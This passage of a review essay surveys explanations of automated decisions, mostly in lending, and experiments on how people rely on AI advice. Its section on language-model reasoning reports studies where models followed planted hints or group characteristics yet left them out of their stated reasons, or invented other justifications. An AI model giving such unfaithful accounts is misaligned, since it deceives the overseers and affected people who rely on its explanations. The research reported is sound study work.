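| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar features, though the decision may be right | LIME |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant herself.

### Why common explanations show only an error nearby

An explanation describes what a model does, so a reader can spot a mistake only by comparing that behavior with what the model should do. Freiesleben and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that three common expectations are right.

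People expect almost identical applicants to get the same answer. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Telling the applicant this would be a counterfactual explanation, a type that the EU's highest court has suggested for automated credit decisions. The explanation reveals a mistake, since asking for 38 more hardly makes anyone a better risk, but it doesn't show which decision was wrong, and perhaps the model should have refused both requests.

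A toy model from the same paper shows how that can happen. Each applicant has a single number x between 0 and 1, which is also the true chance that they will repay, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The faulty model works like this:

estimate = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

The model therefore approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused and learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. Her refusal is correct, and the error is the approval at 0.26.

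People also expect a better record to improve their chances, and LIME can reveal that it doesn't. For an applicant at 0.60, LIME would correctly show that a higher number lowers the model's estimate, which makes no sense for a lender. Yet the model correctly approves everyone from 0.51 to 0.70, so all its decisions around this applicant are right even though its estimates are wrong.

A third expectation is that certain facts are enough to settle a case. Anchors, another explanation method, finds a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision in similar cases, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". A reader who believes that ten years in the same job are enough for approval may notice that the two rules conflict. If the reader's rule is correct and the two rules cover enough of the same people, the model must be wrong about some of them. The applicant in the paper's counterexample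 is not one of them. If she were, and the reader's rule were correct, her ten years in the job would show that the refusal was wrong even without the anchor.

Almost every model makes some errors, so finding one near a particular decision is weak evidence about that decision. The German Credit example does not show how common such absurdities are, because Freiesleben and colleagues picked the most extreme case among the refused applicants and used a deliberately overgrown decision tree. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

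An absurd explanation may still be a good reason to look at a case again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. An applicant who is refused a loan and learns that she would have got a larger one should be able to get a review on that basis alone.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

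Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. The simplest is proof that the lender's information is wrong. For example, the two missed payments might belong to another customer, so that the applicant's true score is 50. An applicant who argues this way assumes that the lender's formula is sound, which the lender can hardly deny.

To make the argument, the applicant needs to know what the lender has recorded about her and what the model would do with the correct figures. A counterfactual provides this only by chance. One about the missed payments would expose the mix-up, but "if you had earned 40,000 we would have approved you" is just as true and would not help her find the error.

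She can also appeal to *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender could have used this formula, which is just as accurate overall:

score = 25 + income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

Even with the two missed payments, the applicant now scores 25 + 30 − 4 = 51 and gets the loan. If the lender had no good reason to prefer one formula to the other, it had no better grounds for refusing her than for approving her.

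To measure such disagreement, the lender could train many models on the same data, varying only choices that are equally defensible or arbitrary. If 70 of 100 models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, if the records are accurate, the chance that the lender's way of choosing a model misjudges her is at least the smaller of the two shares.

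That is a strong reason to reconsider her application, but it does not prove that she should get the loan. If refusal is correct, the 70 models and the lender were right. A lender that reversed every such refusal but left equally doubtful approvals alone would in effect lower its approval threshold.

The applicant may also have evidence that the model didn't use, such as proof that a fault at her bank blocked both payments. In that case, the lender's record is accurate and its model may be right about most people with two missed payments, but she is not like most of them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the model makes the best possible use of it. But lenders don't have a model for every document an applicant might send in, so she will usually have to persuade a person, and a hurried loan officer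 may not make the best use of her evidence.

To support all these challenges, a lender would have to show applicants their data, let them test other inputs, train extra models and read whatever people submit. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this could be expensive and could expose trade secrets. They reply that an organisation unable to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision at all, but that is a judgement about priorities, which their proofs cannot settle. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the lender wants to get its decisions right, and don't say what happens if it would rather not find its mistakes.

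### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people subject to AI decisions test a limited number of counterfactuals themselves. The changes that would help someone get a loan next time, such as a higher income, are rarely the ones that would expose an unfair decision, such as a different race or sex. An organisation that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can therefore choose one that doesn't expose unfairness. For example, several employers turned down Kyle Behm after a personality test. They could have told him that a PhD would have got him an interview. If he had been able to choose the counterfactuals himself, he could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have changed the decision.

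This would fix two weaknesses of the usual counterfactual explanation. The organisation could no longer decide which facts are disclosed, and people could use what they know about themselves. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his bipolar disorder hadn't affected his work, so a counterfactual about the test was much more useful to him than it would be to someone without such reports.

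However, queries are an indirect way to find wrong data. An applicant whose debts the bank has recorded incorrectly might eventually find the error by testing different amounts, but she would see it at once if the bank showed her its records. People who use queries also have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that usually leaves patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. To argue this, he would have to know some medicine and guess that his diet had influenced the prediction.

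The number of queries has to be limited, because someone who could ask without limit might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. But a person may have many useful questions to ask, since characteristics can affect a decision in combination. For example, a model might refuse a woman who is not white, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Two such characteristics give three changes to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's idea of case workers, who could help people choose their questions, and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

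A true explanation can mislead an applicant when more than one fact justifies the refusal, even if the rules are public and unobjectionable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing while owning a home and holding assets above the $100,000 limit. Either fact rules the family out. A language model correctly explained the refusal by the assets, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the agency would refuse it because of the home.

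Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules for computer access and US benefits. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of refusals with two or more independent reasons had no single reason that was enough to act on. This percentage counts every possible combination of facts equally, so it is not a share of real applicants. Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI named enough reasons in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while the weakest open model did so in 23%. Even the better models often failed to name enough when four or more reasons applied.

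When asked whether the stated reasons were true, an AI judge passed nearly all of the bad explanations. A strong judge caught the problem when asked whether acting on those reasons would work. An agency that audits its letters only for accuracy would miss the same problem.

### What no single reason can reveal

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a lender, which approves 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The other 110 applicants get letters with true reasons, such as low income or missed payments. Women are half as likely as men to get a loan (30% ÷ 60% = 0.5), but none of the letters mentions this. Calculating that ratio requires the results of all 200 applications, including the successful ones.

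Even someone who collected all 110 refusal letters, 40 from men and 70 from women, could not tell whether women were refused at a higher rate. If 175 women had applied, 70 refusals would be a 40% refusal rate, the same as for the men. An investigator needs to know how many people applied, who they were and how many succeeded.

Asking "would you have approved me if I were a man?" does not solve the problem. If the model uses sex directly, the answer may reveal that it treated this woman worse because of her sex. That would be a serious finding, but as Huang and Grote point out, it would not establish that the model disadvantages women as a group. If sex is not an input, as in our lender's formula, changing it makes no difference, even though the lender's reliance on income could still produce the whole gap. The ratio alone also doesn't settle whether the gap is unjust. To judge that, we would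 need to know whether income predicts repayment equally well for both groups and whether a less unequal rule would work as well.

Comparing many explanations can contribute to such an investigation. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants from different groups who have similar merits and checks whether the model's explanations for them are consistent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests for equal treatment using the explanations for a whole population, and finds that SHAP gives steadier results than LIME. These tests are reliable only if the explanations are, and according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations can hide a discriminatory model.

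### When explanation methods disagree

Post-hoc methods can give different accounts of the same model even when no one is trying to mislead. In a credit-risk model that Pratama and Tseng examined, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that publishes only its main criteria would therefore include or omit home ownership depending on which method it used. On the German Credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed on whether a feature helped or hurt, though they showed similar patterns for loan size and length.

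Explanations also vary between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, in which models built from decision trees and models that add up weighted inputs gave systematically different attributions. Both explanations can still be correct. An applicant who earns 20,000 and has missed two payments fails under both of our lender's formulas, with scores of 30 and 41. The missed payments lower her score by 10 points under one formula and 4 under the other. Each figure correctly describes its formula, but neither measures how risky she is.

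Testing which explanation is more faithful may not settle disagreements about a single model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One type of test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes.

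The explanation "income" for our applicant's refusal fails one test and passes the other. Both tests replace whatever they remove with the average applicant's value. The first keeps only her income of 30,000. Her score is then 50 and she gets the loan, so income alone does not produce the refusal. The second removes only her income. She again scores 50, so the refusal does depend on income. At a lender that refuses anyone with either a low income or a missed payment, the results would be reversed.

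Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests check different claims, and that an explanation's purpose should determine which claim matters. They apply this argument to one bank's proposal for selecting the reasons given in adverse action notices, which US lenders must send when they refuse credit. They found that this setting justified some of the bank's choices and left others open. A regulator that demands "accurate" reasons without naming a test therefore leaves lenders some room to choose a test that suits their method.

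Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank the methods by legal usefulness. They gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 on several properties and weighted the marks by what each provision of the Act seems to require. For Article 86, under which people can ask for an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, the score is the average of faithfulness, robustness (whether the explanation is stable and hard to manipulate) and brevity. Their marks and formula give these results for four of the methods:

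| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors comes second because its rules are short, even though it gets the lowest possible mark for stability. The marks are expert opinions, which ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised one by one. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply only when its values are calculated exactly, and some common versions approximate them.

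More seriously, none of the properties measures whether an explanation helps someone challenge a decision, which is part of the purpose of Article 86. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that even SHAP values designed around counterfactuals could reliably reveal an inaccuracy close to the applicant's case, because these values depend heavily on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant. The method with the best score may therefore be of little use to someone who wants a decision overturned.

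### Reasons written by language models

When a language model both makes a decision and explains it, researchers can test whether the explanation discloses a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of training affected the rate more than model size did. Size does seem to help with another kind of explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change would have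 altered their answer, and each doubling in size raised the share of correct replies by about 12 percentage points.

Young's rates cover everything a model writes, including the working that precedes its answer. A user may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked at the two separately in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

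| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer left out the hint about two-thirds of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned it in its 819 answers. These figures are rough, because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and would have missed paraphrases. Some models might also have made the same mistake without the hint. In an earlier comparison, three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

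Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so these tests may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable rate of unfaithfulness dangerous. They require a faithful explanation to meet four conditions: the stated steps matter to the result, the result really depends on them, nothing important is missing, and the reasoning is sound.

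Barez and colleagues regard explanations that actively mislead as worse than those that are merely incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised shortcut, but described the method taught in schools. They class an explanation that omits such a shortcut as incomplete rather than false, so it can still be useful once someone has checked it. An explanation is actively misleading when a model follows a hint and then invents a different justification. An applicant who challenged the invented reason would be arguing about something that hadn't decided her case.

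In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in decisions about loans, jobs and university places. They changed one characteristic at a time in thousands of applications and compared the decisions of seven language models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion. When this change reversed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as too high in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

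Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, usually with no mention of this in their replies, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Other differences introduced by the changes might partly explain them, and all seven models are now old. Still, each reply looked like a normal credit assessment, and the researchers could see the influence only by comparing many pairs.

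*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) proposes a way to make explanations more faithful without access to the model's workings. If the model cites only income and debts to explain a loan refusal, the lender deletes everything else from the application and asks again, so a sentence about religion can no longer affect the result. The method made explanations more faithful on two datasets. Because it changes the information the model uses, some applicants would get a different decision. A formal writing style would be harder to remove because it runs through the whole application.

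## Experiments with people who decide with AI

A loan officer who can overrule a score is responsible for catching its mistakes, and laws that require human oversight assume that people in this position can do so. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the officer reads it, understands it and acts on it when it points to an error. Researchers can test whether people do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

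### How the experiments work

In the usual design, people judge a series of cases for which the researchers know the correct answers. Some participants work alone, some see an AI system's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. Some of the advice is wrong. If the researchers assign participants to these groups at random, and enough people take part, a clear difference between the groups must come from what they saw.

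Suppose researchers gave three groups of loan officers 100 old applications with known outcomes. Two of the groups also see a score, which points the wrong way in 20 cases. The average results might look like this:

| | No score | Score | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the score (1 to 7) | – | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Right scores followed | – | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong scores followed | – | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
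| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 | 78 |

The officers who saw explanations trusted the score more and followed it 86 times instead of 70. The score was right in eight of those 16 additional cases and wrong in the other eight, so the number of correct decisions did not change. A lender that only asked its officers how much they trusted the score would have considered the explanations a success.

The tie depends on how often the score is wrong. If officers reacted the same way to a score that was wrong 40 times out of 100, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 76 to 66. If the score was wrong only 10 times, explanations would raise correct decisions from 79 to 84. Researchers choose the error rate, and have used rates from 16% to 50%, so overall accuracy is hard to compare across experiments. Separate counts of how often people follow right and wrong advice are more informative.

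### Early findings

In early studies, people often made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they compared, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow its advice more often improves their decisions, whether or not they understand the advice.

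Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not raise accuracy further (88%), and explanations prepared by a person did not help significantly either.

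The average combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. The AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly ones that people working alone would not have made. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and become warier of the AI.

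In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely study individual explanations. They showed 199 participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and listed the ingredients it had recognised. In a quarter of cases it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, an error anyone could have found by comparing the list with the photo.

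Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. The results for finding the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
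| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice but did not noticeably improve their overall results. Participants who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The advice always came with an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 8% can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

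Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked when people would find it worthwhile to check an AI's answer. Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess a file alone. If checking the AI's explanation takes 18 minutes, because it means reading the same documents, a busy officer will be tempted to skip both and accept the AI's score. If the explanation points to one record that takes a minute to verify, checking is much less work than assessing the file. In many earlier experiments, checking had been about as much work as doing the task.

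Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, people who saw explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. People also followed wrong advice less often when the explanations were easier to understand and when a correct answer paid more.

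These results show that explanations can do more than persuade, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can verify a route by following it to the end. A loan officer can check "missed payments −10" against the records and still not know whether 10 points is the right penalty or whether the applicant will repay.

Explanations may also fail to help people who know the subject well. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for a diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. This last difference was not statistically significant.

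The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This could have warned the clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong features, but they mostly did not draw that conclusion.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. Combining people with AI did produce gains when people alone were better than the AI alone. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it is more accurate than their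 staff.

### Police officers, surgeons and hospital staff

More recent experiments have tested professionals with realistic systems. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) studied predictive policing, in which software recommends where to send patrols. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people recruited online who had no police experience.

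In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and picked one of several possible crime hotspots on a map. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one in text, in pictures or in both. The text gave the AI's confidence, the weight of factors such as past crimes and nearby escape routes, and a similar case from police records. The AI's choice counted as wrong in four rounds.

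The officers picked the correct hotspot in about four of eight rounds, and the lay participants in about three. None of the explanations made the lay participants better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation, but did not trust the AI more because of them. Officers who saw the combined explanation rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers.

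Mehrotra and colleagues call the officers' higher trust worrying because their decisions were no better. However, the 12 officers were split into four groups of three, one for each kind of explanation, so one enthusiastic officer could have produced much of the difference. The result for the lay participants is more reliable because each group had 45 people.

The bigger problem is that the researchers decided which hotspot counted as correct in each round, because nobody can know where a patrol would have prevented a crime. Even a careful reader may not have been able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations did not help, but it can't show whether better ones would have.

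*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. It describes one of the eight, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

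An explanation can also change where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a scheduling tool with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans. The tool suggested six changes to a plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". On average, staff accepted 4.4 of the six changes without reasons and 4.5 with them.

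Eye-tracking glasses showed that when the screen gave reasons for the advice, the typical share of viewing time that staff spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan by hand. Checking less would be useful if the advice were good but risky if it were bad, because the plan is where a mistake would show up. The experiment measured how much advice staff accepted, but not whether they were right to accept it.

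Telling overseers how uncertain a prediction is, instead of explaining it, also causes problems. The same tool could show a range around its forecasts of how much care patients would need. When staff had to name the days with the most or least certain forecasts, they were often wrong. Their confidence in their own decisions also fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while their ability to read the forecasts in other ways did not clearly change.

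### Reasoning text from language models

Language models can explain their advice in fluent prose, which may persuade people more than a list of weights would. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a situation in which a human overseer should be especially valuable because they know something the AI doesn't.

Researchers asked 752 online participants to decide which job candidates to hire, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and were paid for correct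 decisions.

Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw one or three lines of reasoning. In the second half, participants who saw no reasoning ended up agreeing with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw one line and 81.7% for those who saw three. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with one line and 15.0 with three.

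This is good evidence that reasoning can persuade people to give up a better-informed judgment. The experiment was large, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But the effect was small, and everyone still gained a lot from the extra rating. Reasoning had also slightly improved decisions in the first half, which left less room for improvement and may explain part of the difference.

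Similarly, a loan officer may know that a bank fault blocked an applicant's payments. A well-written paragraph about the applicant's payment history adds nothing to that knowledge, but it could still make the officer less willing to approve the loan.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of text. They gave 125 high school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The questions were meant to be too hard for participants to solve by themselves. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned extra money for every correct judgment.

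| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures weakly support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones.

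The arguments for and against look best because no other text clearly improved both figures. But each group had only 25 people, the difference between 47% and 54% is small, and the main text of the paper gives no significance tests. Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar idea, showing the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice but did not become significantly more accurate.

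Participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it after the answer was given, and the full reasoning helpful in 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas when they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An organisation that chose its explanations by asking users which they liked might therefore choose those that make users least careful.

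Citing sources also has mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even though they supported the answer poorly. A link makes checking easier for people who open it, but others may take it as a sign that someone has already checked the answer.

### How the choice of measure changes the finding

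In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. The experiments scored this behaviour in three different ways.

Ten of the experiments measured only whether people's final decisions matched the AI's advice when it was right and differed from it when it was wrong. This measure is simple, but it does not distinguish people who made a mistake because of the AI's advice from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

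Another ten experiments used a method from 2023 that compares people's final decisions with their first ones. It counts only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differed, so it leaves out those in which both independently made the same mistake. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's answer when the advice was right.

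The remaining two experiments tested whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse. They covered all eight combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. The influence counted as harmful when someone who was right at first gave in to wrong advice. Wrong advice could also count as helpful, if someone who was wrong at first saw it and then found the right answer, perhaps because it made them think again.

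An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose loan officers make a first decision on 20 applications with wrong scores. They get 10 right, and in the other 10 they make the same mistake as the score. They then see the score, with or without an explanation:

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first and stayed right | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong at first but corrected the mistake | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
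| Ended up with the wrong score's answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 60% |

The explanation reduced overreliance from 60% to 50% when measured by final decisions, but it made officers worse at standing by a correct judgment when measured by relative self-reliance. Both results are correct because the explanation led two officers to abandon good decisions and helped four notice a mistake they had shared with the AI. A lender would want to know about both effects, which neither measure shows alone.

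The measures also affect how researchers run their experiments. To compare a person's first decision with their final one, researchers have to ask for a decision before showing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Buçinca and colleagues had used this same step to make people think harder, so experiments that include it may underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the officer sees the score on opening the file.

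Raees and Papangelis report mixed results from attempts to improve how people rely on AI. Cognitive forcing, second opinions and designs that made checking easier helped in some experiments. Explanations that listed important features or showed similar cases generally had no effect. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so an improvement in one and no effect in another may not be contradictory findings about explanations.

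### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several accounts of overreliance, which predict different things about what would reduce it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and that they follow the AI based on a general impression of it rather than examining each explanation. If so, the content of an explanation should matter little, and several results fit this prediction. In the hiring experiment, three lines of reasoning persuaded people no more than one did. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations prepared by a person worked no better than those produced by software.

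The exam questions fit less well with the idea that any explanation simply makes the AI look clever. If that were so, the full reasoning should have led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, and it did not. A better test would change the content of the explanation while keeping everything else the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this by inserting gaps, contradictions and fabrications into a model's reasoning, and it separately varies how confident the model sounds.

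Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people follow wrong advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. This account has the best direct support, since overreliance changed when the researchers changed the effort or the reward. It also fits the policing experiment, where 12 lay participants wrote that they followed the AI when its explanation was too hard, because working out whether the AI was right was too much trouble. This account could also explain why the recruiters in an experiment mentioned earlier made less effort when they had a more accurate system.

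The effort of checking explains the hiring experiment poorly, because participants had already made their own decision with the extra rating in front of them and could keep it without further work. They still changed their minds more often when they saw the AI's reasoning. Something about the text must have made them doubt their decision, and a more natural explanation is that it made the AI seem competent.

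People may also lack the knowledge to spot the error. Without any explanation, participants in the exam experiment who said they knew the answer to a question judged the AI correctly about 80% of the time, although there were few such cases. Those who said they could not solve the question were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. For this second group, reasoning or two-sided arguments raised accuracy to between 57% and 59%, while the one-sided argument raised it to only 51%. The results with book reviews also suggest that knowledge matters, because people given explanations resisted the kind of mistake they would not have made themselves.

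The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were misled despite their training, so ignorance of the subject is not the whole problem. They surely knew that bone density is a poor guide to lung disease, but they may not have known how to read a highlighted image, or that a model can be right about most patients for a reason that fails for others. Training loan officers in lending might likewise do little to help them interpret SHAP values.

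These accounts can all be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. For a lender, the account based on the effort of checking suggests the most practical remedy. An explanation such as "two missed payments, in March and April", with a link to the bank records, lets the officer quickly find an error in the data, though it would not show whether the penalty for missed payments is too high.

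### From the experiment to the office

Most of these participants were not overseers. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of 22 studies used novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Participants who judged beer reviews spent about 17 seconds on each and earned five cents per correct answer. Loan officers are trained and responsible for the result, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings suggest that higher stakes would make them check more. But they may also have dozens of files to get through and a manager who measures their speed.

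The error rates also differ. People have good reason to stay alert when half the advice is wrong, but an officer who sees one bad score in 100 gets little practice at spotting errors and may reasonably stop looking. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment also got immediate feedback, while a lender may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

Few experiments follow people long enough to see whether they learn to recognise an AI system's weaknesses or lose the skill to judge without it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that records of real conversations with language models show what people say next, but mostly not what they believe or finally decide. Researchers can either observe natural behaviour without knowing whether it was right, or use an artificial setting where they know the right answer.

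Almost all of these experiments score decisions one at a time, so they can't show whether an overseer would notice that the AI treats women or a religious minority worse. Jabbour and colleagues came closest to testing this by using models biased against certain kinds of patient, and explanations did not protect those patients. An experiment on lending discrimination would have to give loan officers many cases, let them compare groups, and measure both how they decided each application and whether they reported unequal treatment.

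## Experiments with people whom AI decides about

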